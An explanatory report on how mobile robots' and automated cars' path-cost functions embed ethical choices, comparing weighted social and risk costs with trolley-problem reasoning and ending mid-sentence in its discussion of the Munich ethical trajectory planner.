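# Ethics in a robot's path costs compared with explicit trolley-problem reasoning

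## How a robot chooses a path, and what the trolley problem asks

A mobile service robot moves among people while doing a job such as delivering linen in a hospital, guiding visitors, cleaning a station floor or patrolling a car park. Its route-finding software, the planner, usually gives each possible path a number, called the cost, and chooses the path with the lowest. The formula that calculates this number is the cost function. In its simplest form, it gives higher costs to paths that are longer or closer to walls. It can also raise the cost of paths that disturb people, for instance by passing too close to them.

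Discussions of machine ethics often start with the trolley problem, a set of philosophical cases in which someone can save five people only if one other person dies. These cases suggest a design that differs from path costs by adding explicit moral reasoning, a separate step in which the robot judges actions by stated moral principles or by their predicted effects on people. Robots with this step exist in laboratories. The roboticist Winfield (2025) describes one that scores the likely outcomes for a "proxy human" (another robot standing in for a person) and leaves its own path to head the proxy off from danger. Some engineers and philosophers think a robot with well-chosen path costs doesn't need this step.

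### Finding the cheapest path

Indoor robots commonly plan on a costmap, a grid laid over the floor plan in which each cell carries the cost of passing through it. The experiments in *Planner-Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation* (2026) used Nav2, the navigation package of the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source collection of robot software. The cells were 5 cm across, and the software treated the vehicle as a circle of 24 cm radius. The costmap used for the route had three layers: the mapped walls, the obstacles that the laser scanner detected, and an "inflation" layer that added cost up to 55 cm around both, so that the lowest-cost path would keep some distance from them.

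A grid of this kind is a simple graph, a set of points with steps between them and a cost on each step. What the planner wants is the cheapest chain of steps from the robot to its goal. *Intelligent Hotel ROS-based Service Robot* (2020) gives the rule that every such chain obeys:

$$g(s) = \min_{s' \in nbrs(s)} \big(c(s, s') + g(s')\big)$$

Here g(s) is the lowest cost of getting from cell s to the goal, each s′ is a neighbour of s, and c(s, s′) is the cost of stepping from s to s′. For each neighbour, the robot adds the cost of stepping there to the lowest cost of getting from there to the goal, and g(s) is the smallest of these totals.

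Dijkstra's algorithm finds a lowest-cost path across the whole map. It starts at one end of the route with a total of zero and records the cost of reaching each adjoining cell. It then repeatedly moves to the unvisited cell with the lowest total and updates the totals for that cell's neighbours. When the other end of the route has the lowest total of the remaining cells, no better path can exist, and the algorithm traces the path back step by step. The A* algorithm (pronounced "A star") saves work by adding an estimate of the remaining cost, such as the straight-line distance, to each total. As long as the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost, A* also returns a lowest-cost path.

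*From the Desks of ROS Maintainers* (2023), a survey of the algorithms in Nav2, describes route planners as extensions of Dijkstra's algorithm at their core, and adds that the meaning of "optimal" varies with the application. The search guarantees the lowest-cost path under whatever costs it receives, so the path will be optimal even if the costs were chosen foolishly or callously.

People move, so a route can become outdated while the robot is driving it. In Nav2's default set-up, the robot recomputes its route once a second, according to the developer's guide *nav2 deep dive*. Nav2's official documentation, *Configuring Planner Server*, gives the same figure as the default expected rate, below which the software issues a warning. Developers can set a higher rate, such as the 20 a second in the teaching example *Adding Path Planning from Nav2*. Between route updates, a local planner steers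 the robot by issuing velocity commands. In *GenNav* (2020), an indoor navigation system, Dijkstra's algorithm finds the route and the Dynamic Window Approach does the local planning, using its own costmap. At one update a second, a robot driving at half a metre a second would plan about forty times along a 20 m corridor, so no single plan is "the decision" about a person standing there.

### A patient in the corridor

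Suppose a hospital robot has to deliver medicines and can go two ways. The direct corridor is 20 m long, but a patient is sitting in it, and the robot would have to pass close to the chair. The other way round is 28 m and empty. The cost function has two parts, the length of the path in metres and a penalty for closeness to people. The penalty is 10 for the corridor and 0 for the detour. A weight, w, fixes how much the penalty counts against the length:

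$$\text{cost} = \text{length} + w \times \text{penalty}$$

At w = 0.5, the corridor costs 20 + 5 = 25 and the detour costs 28, so the robot drives past the patient. At w = 1, the corridor costs 30, so the robot takes the detour, which still costs 28. The choice changes at w = 0.8, where 20 + 10w = 28. The two paths tie at that value, and some incidental detail of the search determines which one the robot takes.

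The program contains no moral terms, such as rules about patients or notions of dignity or consent. Yet the number w, which an engineer may have picked in an afternoon because the robot's movements looked about right, determines whether the robot brushes past a sick person's chair. At w = 1, the robot will travel up to 10 m farther to spare someone this much closeness; at w = 0.5, up to 5 m. Whoever sets w is therefore deciding how many metres of extra travel a patient's comfort is worth, even if they would be reluctant to state a figure.

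The weight affects the robot's choice only through its product with the penalty. An engineer who halves the penalty scale and doubles w therefore changes nothing, and one who forgets to include closeness has in effect set w to zero. The choice also depends on the building. If the detour were lengthened to 31 m, the robot with w = 1, with the same software and the same patient, would go past the patient instead of taking the detour (a total of 30 against 31).

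Working systems use a formula of the same form. The *ROS Navigation Tuning Guide* (2017) gives the cost of a cell as a neutral cost plus a factor times the cell's costmap value, which runs from 0 to 252. The neutral cost, charged on every cell, corresponds to length, and the factor corresponds to w. The guide also reports a side effect that the corridor sum doesn't suggest. If the factor is too high, the costs around obstacles form a plateau, so the whole width of a narrow hallway becomes equally undesirable and the route no longer keeps to the middle. Raising a weight for the sake of caution can therefore remove the difference in cost between passing close to an obstacle and passing even closer. The obstacles in the guide are walls, but the same probably applies to people, since a costmap holds one kind of number for both.

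### The trolley problem

The trolley problem comes from a paper about abortion, *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967), which compares two cases. In the first, the driver of a runaway tram can only choose between two narrow tracks, one with five workmen on it and the other with one. Anyone on the track he takes will die. In the second, rioters will kill five hostages unless a judge produces a culprit, and the judge can save them only by having an innocent man framed and executed. Foot assumed that the driver should steer towards the one workman, but that most people would be appalled at a judge who also sacrificed one person to save five.

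One explanation of the difference is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a person may sometimes bring about as a foreseen side effect what they may not aim at. The judge's plan requires a death, but the driver's does not, and it would be better if the man on the track survived by clinging to the tunnel wall. Foot thought the doctrine had real force but preferred an explanation based on two kinds of duty. Negative duties, to refrain from injuring others, are generally stricter than positive duties, to bring them aid. The driver will injure someone whatever he does, so his negative duties conflict and he should do the least injury he can. The judge would be injuring someone in order to bring aid, so a negative duty conflicts with a positive one. Foot's distinction also explains why doctors may give a scarce drug to five patients who each need a fifth of the dose that one other patient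 needs, but may not kill one person to make a serum for several others.

Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985) gives the choice to a bystander instead of the driver. In Bystander at the Switch, the driver has fainted, and someone walking by the track can throw a switch that turns the trolley away from the five and onto the one. A bystander who does nothing lets five people die but kills nobody. If killing one were always worse than letting five die, the bystander would have to leave the switch alone, but Thomson thought it clear that the bystander may throw it. Yet a surgeon may not cut up a healthy visitor to supply organs to five dying patients, which is also killing one to save five. So the difference between killing and letting die cannot explain both judgments on its own.

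Perhaps the trouble with the surgeon is that he uses the young man as a means. Under Thomson's test, an agent uses the one person only if the rescue would have failed had that person not been there. By this test, the surgeon uses the young man, but the bystander doesn't use the man on the side track. Thomson then changed the case so that the side track loops back to the five, and the trolley would reach them if the one man weren't heavy enough to stop it. The bystander now needs him as much as the surgeon needs the young man, but Thomson still thought the bystander may turn the trolley, since a bit of extra track could hardly make so great a moral difference.

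In the footbridge case, which first appeared in a 1976 article of hers, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Everybody she asked said it would be wrong to push him. She explained the difference between the two cases in terms of rights. The bystander who turns the trolley makes an existing threat fall on fewer people. Turning a trolley does not in itself wrong anyone, whereas toppling a man off a bridge wrongs him even if he lands unhurt.

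Philosophers still disagree about whether a bystander may turn the trolley onto one person to save five. Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, recounts that in 2008 Thomson gave up on solving the problem and decided that no solution was needed, because turning the trolley had been impermissible all along. A textbook summary from Oxford University Press gives her reasoning. If the bystander could also turn the trolley onto himself, morality would not require him to die for the five, but he could hardly impose on a stranger a sacrifice that he declines to make. And if he may not turn the trolley onto the stranger when he has this third option, it is hard to see why he may do so when he lacks it. Others defend her earlier view that the bystander may turn the trolley, including William FitzPatrick, whose chapter Lillehammer introduces in the essay collection *The Trolley Problem*.

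The switch and footbridge cases are awkward for someone designing a planner because the numbers of deaths are the same but the moral verdicts differ. If the cost of an action is the number of deaths that follow from it, both cases compare a cost of 1 with a cost of 5, so a program that takes the lowest cost turns the trolley and pushes the man. Thomson, who was not discussing machines, made the general point that judgments about which acts are worse do not by themselves settle what is permissible. A planner has only a ranking of actions from better to worse, unless someone builds in more.

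### From the tram to the automated car

Lillehammer notes that "trolley problem" strictly means the puzzle of why people judge two cases with the same death toll differently, but is also used loosely for any schematic case in which a few people choose among a few actions with fixed outcomes. The loose sense spread to robotics. From here on, "trolley case" means a choice in which every option harms someone and the outcomes are known.

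The best-known example for cars is the tunnel problem, which the philosopher Jason Millar set out in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). An automated car is approaching a narrow tunnel on a single-lane mountain road when a child runs out, trips and falls in the middle of the lane. The car can hit and kill the child, or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill its passenger. Unlike the usual trolley problem, which sets five lives against one, this case sets one life against another, and one of the two people bought or hired the car. Millar asked how the car should react, but he cared at least as much about who should decide. He saw the choice as close to an end-of-life decision for the passenger, and thought that engineers who fix the answer in advance treat the passenger as a paternalistic doctor treats a patient.

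A cost function can also represent the tunnel case. If it gives each death the same weight, the two options tie, and if it gives a passenger's death slightly more weight than a pedestrian's, the car hits the child. This cost function is no more complicated than the one in the hospital corridor, but the stakes are much higher. The tunnel case also assumes certainty about who will die, which a real planner rarely has. Foot had already remarked that in real life it would hardly ever be certain that the man on the track would be killed. There is a separate dispute over whether we can learn anything about robots from cases that assume such certainty.

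### Two versions of the claim

The view that ethics belongs in a robot's path costs has a weak form and a strong form. According to the weak form, what the costs penalise, and how heavily, settles most of the moral questions about how the robot moves among people. According to the strong form, a robot with the right costs does not need explicit moral reasoning, meaning a further step that judges its actions by moral principles or by their effects on people.

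The corridor example supports the weak claim, since it shows an ordinary weight deciding how a robot treats a patient. It does very little to support the strong one. "Most" leaves out some cases, and those could be rare and still be the ones that matter, just as brakes matter on a car that seldom needs them. The strong claim is that ethical reasoning can be finished before the robot leaves the workshop, which allows that whoever chose w may have thought hard about it.

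This report discusses automated cars alongside service robots because most of the formal work on risk, meaning the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, concerns cars. A car collision can kill, and a manoeuvre that protects one road user may endanger another. A delivery robot at walking pace endangers people very differently from a car at motorway speed, but their planners are similar enough for the work on cars to apply to robots. A car's planner also generates candidate paths, gives each a number and chooses the path with the lowest.

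## Costs for disturbing people: how service robots plan their routes

Between May 2011 and November 2014, four robots called CoBots drove 1,006 km through office buildings, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. They carried objects and escorted visitors without a researcher following them. *The 1,000-km Challenge* (Biswas and Veloso, 2016) reports 3,199 deployments totaling nearly 1,280 hours. The CoBots are a useful starting point because they shared corridors with people for years under very simple rules.

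### The CoBots and the carpet

The robots found their way by detecting walls and matching them to a map of the building. According to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Manuela Veloso*, they detected everything else, including people, as obstacles. A person therefore affected the route as a chair did, as something to avoid hitting. Kumar mentions no extra penalty for passing close to someone or driving between two colleagues who were talking. The robots could tell people from furniture. Their logs recorded detected humans ten times a second, and their localisation software separated moving people from tables and walls, though it did so to work out where the robot was.

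The CoBots moved so consistently that the team noticed the robots could wear down the carpet by repeating the same path. A lowest-cost search returns the same route whenever the map and costs are the same, and apparently none of the costs accounted for carpet wear. Carpet is cheap to replace, but someone whose desk is beside the route is also disturbed by every pass, and no single pass is bad enough for anyone to report. A cost that rose with each recent trip along a route would spread the traffic out but make drives slightly longer.

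The team measured localisation, and in more than 93% of deployments no operator had to correct the robot's estimate of its position. Manuela Veloso, who led the project, told the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute that the robots had operated "without a single incident" and had never gone over anyone's foot. That is a good safety record, but it does not show whether the people in the corridors minded the robots.

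*An extended framework for characterizing social robots* (2019) reports that the CoBots, which have no arms, also ask passers-by to press the lift button or put things in their basket. They could not move safely in confined spaces either, and *UAV and Service Robot Coordination for Indoor Object Search Tasks* (2017) explains that they relied on people to find the objects they were to carry. In rare cases a robot emailed its administrators. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *CoBot Mobile Service Robots* calls this "symbiotic autonomy", meaning that the robot keeps track of its own limits and asks people to make up for them. Route costs cannot enable a robot without arms to press a lift button, so the program needs another rule for when to stop and ask.

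### Personal space and conversations

The simplest social cost charges the robot for being near a person. Roboticists took the idea from proxemics, the anthropologist Edward Hall's study of the distances people keep from one another. Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Crowd*, describe a controller with a term of this kind:

$$J_\rho = \alpha_\rho \sum_{i}\sum_{k} \beta \, \exp\left(-\frac{d_{ik}^2}{d_0^2}\right)$$

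Here d_ik is the distance between the robot and person k at step i, d₀ sets how far personal space reaches, and α_ρ and β are multipliers. The plan covers the next two seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds. The total cost is the sum over all steps, so lingering beside someone costs more than passing. If d₀ is 1 m and both multipliers are 1 (chosen for easy arithmetic), a step costs 0.78 at 0.5 m from a person, 0.37 at 1 m, and 0.02 at 2 m.

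This formula goes wrong when two people are talking to each other. If they stand 3 m apart and the robot must get past, driving midway between them, 1.5 m from each, has a cost of 0.21 at that point. Going around the outside, 1 m from the nearer person, has a cost of 0.37. The robot will therefore drive through the conversation, because the formula counts the two people separately and doesn't include the interaction between them.

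Eirale, Leonetti and Chiaberge (2025), in *Learning Social Heuristics for Human-Aware Path Planning*, point out that many social norms depend on what people are doing rather than how they move. For example, it is rude to walk between two people who are talking, even if both are standing still. To respect this norm, a planner must recognise that they are talking and add a cost for crossing the space between them.

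### Joining a queue

Queues have the same problem in a sharper form, since the shortest way to the counter often cuts the line. The planning rule that Eirale and colleagues propose extends the A* search:

$$f(s) = g_n(s) + h_n(s) + w\,\big(g_s(s) + h_s(s)\big)$$

The first two terms are those of ordinary A*. The navigation cost g_n(s) is the cost of getting from the start to cell s, and h_n(s) estimates the remaining navigation cost to the goal. The subscript s in the other two terms stands for "social". The term g_s(s) is the social cost accumulated so far, for instance by crossing a queue, and h_s(s) estimates the social cost still to come. The weight w plays the same role as in the hospital corridor. With g_s alone, the search would account for the queue only on entering it. Adding h_s raises the total for cells that lead to social costs further on, so the search turns to other routes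 sooner.

The team obtained h_s by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error from rewards. The program trained on a grid of 30 by 30 cells with a goal and two people lined up in front of it. The researchers drew an invisible box around them, open only at the tail of the queue, and the program lost points whenever it crossed the box. It learned two sets of predictions at once. The first covered the whole task, and the program used it to choose its moves. The second covered only the expected social cost. If the program had used the second set to choose moves, it would have learned to stay away from people instead of joining the queue. After training, the researchers discarded the first set and gave the second to the planner.

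In the example paths, plain A* drives straight through the queue, while A* with the social terms goes around to the back. On a larger map, the social terms stayed at zero until the robot came near the queue. These are illustrations from grids and simulation, without success rates. The software had the exact position of everyone in the queue, and there were no bystanders who might be mistaken for members of it. The researchers built in the norm when they drew the box, so the robot did not learn it.

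The training also doesn't prevent h_s from exceeding the true remaining cost, so A* is no longer guaranteed to find a lowest-cost path. The route it finds may be more polite than the lowest-cost one, or it may simply be worse.

### Approach, crossing and getting in the way

How a robot moves can bother people as well as where it is. The controller that Trepella and colleagues published in July 2026 therefore also penalizes the way the robot moves. It uses model predictive control. 20 times a second, it plans a short sequence of speeds and turns and carries out only the first. To predict what people will do, it uses an older crowd model, the Social Force Model, which treats pedestrians as if forces pushed them towards their destinations and away from each other.

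The "social work" cost adds up the squares of the forces that the robot would exert on each person in this model:

$$J_{work} = \alpha_{work} \sum_{i}\sum_{k} \lVert \mathbf{F}_{robot \to k} \rVert^2$$

One part of each force slows the person down and the other pushes them sideways, so the cost represents how much people would have to brake or swerve because of the robot. Squaring the forces makes one strong force add more to the cost than several weak ones.

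The heading cost concerns the nearest person. Its main part is

$$J_{long} = \alpha_{s\theta} \sum_i e^{-d^2/d_s^2}\Big(sp(\cos(\theta_i-\phi)) + \alpha_v\, sp(\cos(\theta_i-\psi))\Big)$$

where θ_i is the robot's heading, φ the direction from the robot to the person, ψ the person's own heading, and d the distance between them. The distance d_s sets how far the charge reaches, and sp is a smoothing function that keeps it small when the cosine is negative. The first term in the brackets grows when the robot points at the person, the second when it travels the same way as they do. A robot coming up from behind does both, so it pays more than one that approaches head-on at the same distance. A further part covers crossings. It charges for speed when the two paths meet at right angles, and for turning in front of the person instead of behind.

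This is about the closest the formula comes to penalizing approach from behind, but it's a rough fit because it doesn't account for what the person can see. A robot leading a visitor down a corridor also travels in the same direction as the nearest person, so it would incur the penalty for the whole tour.

The tests ran in simulation, with 30 runs in each of nine scenarios. The full controller reached its goal in 98% of runs, compared with 87% for a version without either the social costs or the crowd model. It was slower, averaging 18.5 seconds instead of 16.6, but stayed farther from people, with an average closest distance of 1.24 m instead of 1.10 m. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the social costs from that of the crowd model's better predictions, though a smaller test that added the social terms one at a time found that the heading cost helped most. One measure of social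 behaviour was social work, which the controller was built to minimise, and no people rated the runs.

### Where the costs come from

Most of these numbers are set by hand. Trepella and colleagues chose a weight for every term and published the weights with their code, and the invisible box around the queue was also drawn by hand. Hand-set costs have the advantage that anyone can look them up and dispute them. But somebody has to foresee each situation, and people do many different things in corridors.

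A second source is people's own behaviour and preferences. Karnan (2024), in *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences*, built robots that learn from both, while warning that learned behaviour may not match what people want. One of his methods uses an operator's ranking of surfaces, such as pavement over grass over bushes, to work out a terrain cost for each arc the robot might drive. When the operator ranked grass and pavement equally, the robot adjusted without relearning what the surfaces look like. His work on social navigation includes SCAND, a dataset of people steering robots considerately through crowds. A robot that imitates such recordings directly may have no weight for anyone to inspect, and it also copies the demonstrators' oversights. Participants in his study generally preferred a hybrid of imitation and classical planning to either alone.

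The newest source of these costs is the vision-language model, a program trained on text and images that can answer questions about a picture. Its training data covers ladders, queues and people taking photographs, so in principle nobody has to mark out an area for each by hand. Two systems from 2026 use these models in different ways.

### Choosing a path or writing the costmap

In *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (February 2026), Fang, Xiao and colleagues let the model choose the path. Their planner builds a costmap from obstacles and from predictions of where people will walk in the next 2.4 seconds. It then uses A* to generate three to six collision-free paths through different intermediate points, and draws them on the camera image. The model describes each path in a sentence, picks one and gives a reason. GPT-4o was too slow for this, so the team used its answers on 4,851 SCAND images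 to train a smaller model. The training examples of good manners therefore came from GPT-4o, although people had driven the robot in the recordings.

The researchers tested a four-legged robot in four staged scenes: a worker on a ladder wiping a glass wall, two people walking and talking, two people taking photographs, and a queue at a vending machine. They compared their system with five others, running three trials per scene. Their system never entered the zones they had marked as off limits, such as a 1.8 m square around the ladder. One rival system, which looks for groups of people, spent over eight seconds in that square, presumably because one worker is not a group, and another hit the ladder. Three trials per scene is very few, and the researchers had decided beforehand what counted as good behaviour in each. A separate test suggests that much of the considerate behaviour comes from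 ordinary prediction. Before the model made any choice, adding 2.4 seconds of prediction reduced the share of sampled paths that cut through a group from 39% to 9%.

G2-Nav, which Liao, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *G2-Nav*, presented in July, has the model write costs instead. Other software detects and tracks the objects in view, and the model gives each a score: 0 to ignore it, 1 to 5 to avoid it with rising urgency, and −1 to follow it as a leader. The planner then works on a costmap:

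$$C = \lambda_1 C_{goal} + \lambda_2 C_{obs} + \lambda_3 C_{obj} + C_{trav}$$

The four terms cover distance to the goal, physical obstacles, scored people and objects, and ground the robot should keep off. Each scored object becomes an elliptical bump on the map, whose height depends on the score and whose shape depends on the object's velocity. A score of −1 makes a dip, which draws the robot in behind someone walking in the same direction. Trepella and colleagues penalize the robot for travelling in the same direction as the nearest person, while G2-Nav can reward it for this, though both methods count as social navigation.

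Liao and colleagues tested six methods in a crowded 150 m campus corridor, running each one six times. A supervisor paused the robot when it was about to hit something or enter a car park.

| Method | Time within 0.3 m of an obstacle (s) | Average travel time (s) | Pauses: collision / car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Window Approach | 11.9 | 392 | 2 / 0 |
| Social Force | 4.4 | 352 | 3 / 13 |
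| PeopleAsPlanner (follows people) | 8.1 | 322 | 6 / 7 |
| CityWalker (learned from videos) | 16.6 | 403 | 15 / 9 |
| System from Fang and colleagues | 10.2 | 518 | 10 / 11 |
| G2-Nav | 6.9 | 278 | 0 / 0 |

G2-Nav was the fastest and the only one that needed no rescue. The Social Force robot did better on distance, but partly because it drove down the middle of the road or headed for the car park. On 83 SCAND recordings, G2-Nav's planned paths were on average 0.55 m from the human operator's, compared with 0.97 m for the February system. G2-Nav's average rose to 1.12 m when every object kept the default score of 3, so the model's scores did bring its paths closer to the operator's.

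The comparison disadvantages the February system more than it appears to. Liao and colleagues ran it on the same general model as their own system, without the special training that Fang and colleagues had given their model. In the corridor, the general model took an average of four seconds to answer, long enough for a robot at its 1 m/s limit to drive 4 m. Such a delay is a bigger problem for a system that waits for a chosen path than for one that keeps replanning on a slightly outdated map.

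The two designs also fail differently. Fang and colleagues report that their model uses only the current image, so it misses the part of a long queue that is out of view. It can also misinterpret scenes with several activities at once, and sometimes the best path isn't among the candidates, so the model can't choose it. G2-Nav can mistake patterns on the ground for its boundaries, and the model may give every object the same score, which makes the robot overcautious.

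The models' prompts also differ. The February prompt specifies a path that follows "common social conventions that most people obey daily" and doesn't interrupt what people are doing. The G2-Nav prompt sets the goal of "safe and efficient forward navigation" and includes nothing about manners. Both systems have moved much of the ethics from the weights into a few lines of English. This complicates the strong claim that good path costs make explicit reasoning unnecessary. A model that compares paths by how much each would interrupt people is judging actions by their effects, in words, even if the subject is etiquette. G2-Nav converts the model's judgment into a path cost, but a costmap produced this way is hardly evidence that a robot needs no such reasoning.

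### What people find comfortable

All these costs rest on guesses about what bothers people. In an April 2026 study, *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, Jafari, Nguyen and Liu asked people directly. Each of 32 volunteers walked towards a robot five times in a hallway 3.2 m wide and rated every encounter from 1 (most dangerous) to 5 (most comfortable). The robot drove at 1.4 m/s for half the volunteers and 2.8 m/s for the rest. The volunteers believed it was autonomous, but an operator was steering it. The study produced 158 usable trials.

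Average comfort was 4.04 at the lower speed and 3.56 at the higher. The researchers measured how strongly comfort was related to six features of the encounter, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1. Comfort was most strongly related to the shortest projected time to collision (0.27), which is roughly how long the robot and person would take to meet if neither changed course. Minimum distance scored 0.22 and speed 0.21. The sideways gap as they passed and the sharpness of the robot's curve showed no statistically significant relation. Comfort rose steeply at around half a metre of distance and then levelled off.

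If that pattern is general, some of the engineering effort is misdirected. A costmap assigns a cost to each location, and that cost is the same however fast the robot drives through it. A controller that plans speeds can penalize moving fast, as the crossing cost of Trepella and colleagues does. Their controller increased average clearance from 1.10 m to 1.24 m, but people may not notice the extra 14 cm.

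Jafari and colleagues also combined all six features into a predictor of comfort that a planner could use in its cost function. Its odds ratio is 3.67, which they describe as "almost 4 times more likely" to be comfortable, but an odds ratio is not a ratio of probabilities. People were comfortable in 64 of the 82 trials (78%) where it predicted comfort and in 31 of the 63 (49%) where it predicted discomfort. It was right in 96 of 145 trials, while always predicting comfort would have been right in 95. It did identify 32 of the 50 uncomfortable encounters, all of which would be missed by always predicting comfort, but a planner that relied on it would treat the other 18 as comfortable. The researchers also tested it on the same data they had used to build it.

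The volunteers were aged 23 to 41 and mostly familiar with robots. They met one robot head-on in a simple hallway, at speeds above the usual 1 m/s or so for mobile robots. Nobody was sitting, ill, in conversation or facing away.

### Comfort, etiquette and morality

Disturbing people is at least partly a moral matter, because the people in a corridor put up with a robot they didn't order while whoever ordered it gets the benefit. Unlike the volunteers in the hallway, the patient in the hospital corridor can't step aside, and a slight annoyance matters more when it recurs on every round and the person can't get away from it.

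But comfort is a poor guide to what matters most in the staged scenes. The worker on the ladder faces the glass and may never notice the robot, so a comfort rating would stay high until the robot knocked the ladder. A small, slow robot could also cut into a queue without making anyone uncomfortable, but it would still take someone else's place. That is unfair, and measures of distance or time to collision don't capture unfairness.

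Conversely, a robot may be right to bother people. If it's carrying urgent medicine, it should spoil the photograph, because the two people can take another. Urgency is a much weaker reason to squeeze past the ladder. With one weight for all social costs, an engineer can't make the robot bolder about photographs without also making it bolder about ladders. Separate weights would help, and so would G2-Nav's scores if the model assigns them sensibly, but its scale runs from "least important" to "safety-critical", which treats rudeness as a mild form of danger. To ask someone to press the lift button, a CoBot has to drive up to them and interrupt them, and nearly every cost in this section would penalise it for doing so.

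## Costs for risk: how a planner divides danger among people

A single scale from rudeness to danger, like G2-Nav's, leaves out who is in danger and how much. Planners for automated cars can estimate this person by person. For each trajectory, meaning a path and the speed at each point along it, the planner estimates how likely the car is to hit each nearby road user and how badly the collision would injure them. It multiplies the two to get that person's risk. An engineer must then decide how to combine these risks, for example by adding them.

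*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that applies a limit on risk before using a cost function that includes four moral principles. Its three authors worked at the Technical University of Munich, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final article in 2023. The planner is a good test of the view that ethics belongs in path costs, because its moral content is in formulas that anyone can check by hand.

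### From candidate trajectories to a choice

The Munich planner repeats four steps. First, it generates candidate trajectories from the car's current state and calculates the risk that each would impose on each road user. Second, it sorts the candidates into four levels. From lowest to highest, these contain trajectories that the car cannot physically drive, those that lead to a collision, those that exceed a limit called the maximum acceptable risk, and valid ones. Third, it takes the highest level that contains any trajectories and calculates a cost for each of them. Fourth, the car follows the lowest-cost trajectory for one time step.

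Suppose the car could overtake a cyclist ahead. If overtaking exceeds the maximum acceptable risk and staying behind does not, the planner rules out overtaking, however much time it would save. If every candidate exceeded the limit, the car would still have to do something, so the planner would drop to the next level.

For valid trajectories, the cost has three parts:

$$J_{total} = J_{Risk} + J_{Comfort} + J_{Mobility}$$

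The comfort part penalises harsh acceleration, and the mobility part penalises slow progress. When no valid trajectory exists, the planner drops both and uses J_Risk alone.

Below the limit, the car still weighs danger against travel time, much as the hospital robot weighed closeness to a patient against distance travelled. It can choose a trajectory just under the limit over a much safer one if the riskier one is fast enough. Geisslinger and colleagues gave no value for the limit. They suggested the current safety level of human drivers as a first indication, but expected that people would widely accept automated cars only if they were significantly safer than that.

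### How badly a collision would hurt

The harm estimate starts from the change in velocity that each party would undergo. For road user A in a collision with B, it is

$$\Delta v_A = \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}\,u, \qquad u = \sqrt{(v_A - v_B\cos\alpha)^2 + (v_B\sin\alpha)^2}$$

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the collision angle. The speed at which the two come together is u, and the fraction in front of it gives most of the change to whoever is lighter. Take a 1,500 kg car at 10 m/s that runs into a cyclist riding ahead at 5 m/s, and let the cyclist and bicycle weigh 90 kg together. The two meet at 5 m/s. The cyclist's velocity changes by 4.7 m/s and the car's by 0.28 m/s, a difference of almost 17 times.

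A second formula turns this change into harm on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c_0 - c_1 \Delta v - c_{area}}}$$

The team used crash records from the US road safety agency, NHTSA, to fit one set of coefficients for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. The term c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. Harm, H, is the probability of an injury that doctors would class as serious or worse.

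Some ethical choices enter through this model, before the planner weighs one person against another. The model ignores age, gender, expected quality of life and damage to property. It also does not rank death above a lifelong disabling injury. A serious injury that heals and a fatal one both fall in the class "serious or worse", so the formula can't distinguish a trajectory that risks the first from one that risks the second, except through the speeds involved. For a service robot, somebody would have to fit the coefficients again, since road crash records are poor evidence of the harm from a linen trolley bumping a patient's chair.

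The planner gets the probability of a collision from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is. It ignores errors in the car's own sensing and steering. It computes the risk to each person at every moment of the trajectory and keeps only the maximum, because the chances of hitting the same person at successive moments are not independent. Passing a cyclist at a risk of 0.01 for an instant therefore counts the same as driving beside them at 0.01 for several seconds. The personal-space cost of Trepella and colleagues adds up over time, so it would be higher for the longer encounter.

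### Four principles in one sum

The risk part of the cost combines four terms:

$$J_{Risk} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

The responsibility term J_R shares its weight, w_B, with J_B. For n road users with risks R₁ to R_n, the terms for total risk and equality are

$$J_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i \qquad\qquad J_E = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} |R_i - R_j|$$

J_B is the average risk, so lowering it lowers the total. The team calls this the Bayes principle and describes it as utilitarian. On its own, it would let the planner put a high risk on one person whenever that lowered the total. J_E, the average difference in risk between two road users, is included to prevent this. It equals zero when everyone bears the same risk.

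The third term looks after the worst-off, an idea that the team takes from John Rawls's theory of justice:

$$J_M = \big(\max_i H_i\big)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma \geq 1$$

This term counts harm and ignores probability. A one-in-a-million chance of a collision with harm 0.9 scores worse on it than a one-in-ten chance of a collision with harm 0.5. The exponent γ keeps the term from outweighing the others, because raising a number below 1 to a higher power makes it smaller. At γ = 1, cutting the greatest possible harm from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers this term by 0.1, while removing a risk of 0.01 from every road user lowers J_B by only 0.01. Equal weights therefore don't guarantee equal influence, and γ is as much a moral setting as the weights are.

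Rawls was also writing about the basic institutions of a society, not individual driving decisions such as a lane change. Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) made a similar criticism in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. As Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, some of the principles are out of context, and they may directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

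### A discount for the responsible

The fourth term reduces the weight of people who create the danger:

$$J_R = \sum_i r_i R_i, \qquad 0 \leq r_i < 1$$

Here r_i is the share of responsibility that the planner assigns to road user i. A road user can be assigned responsibility for breaking traffic rules, for instance when a collision could happen only if a cyclist left every lawful route. Responsibility can also fall on whoever had the better chance to avoid the crash, such as the driver behind in a rear-end collision. Motor vehicles also get a small share for their mass alone, because they bring more danger into traffic.

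One argument for the discount is fairness, and another is deterrence. If pedestrians learn that automated cars always stop, some will step out in front of them on purpose, and giving those people slightly less protection might discourage this. But the planner detects only behaviour, and Geisslinger and colleagues concede that it can't tell a careless pedestrian from one running for their life. The mass rule also applies to the whole vehicle, so a child in the back seat of a heavy car receives the same discount as the person who chose the car.

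There is a more basic problem in the formula as the 2022 preprint gives it. J_B divides by the number of road users and J_R does not. Together the two terms come to

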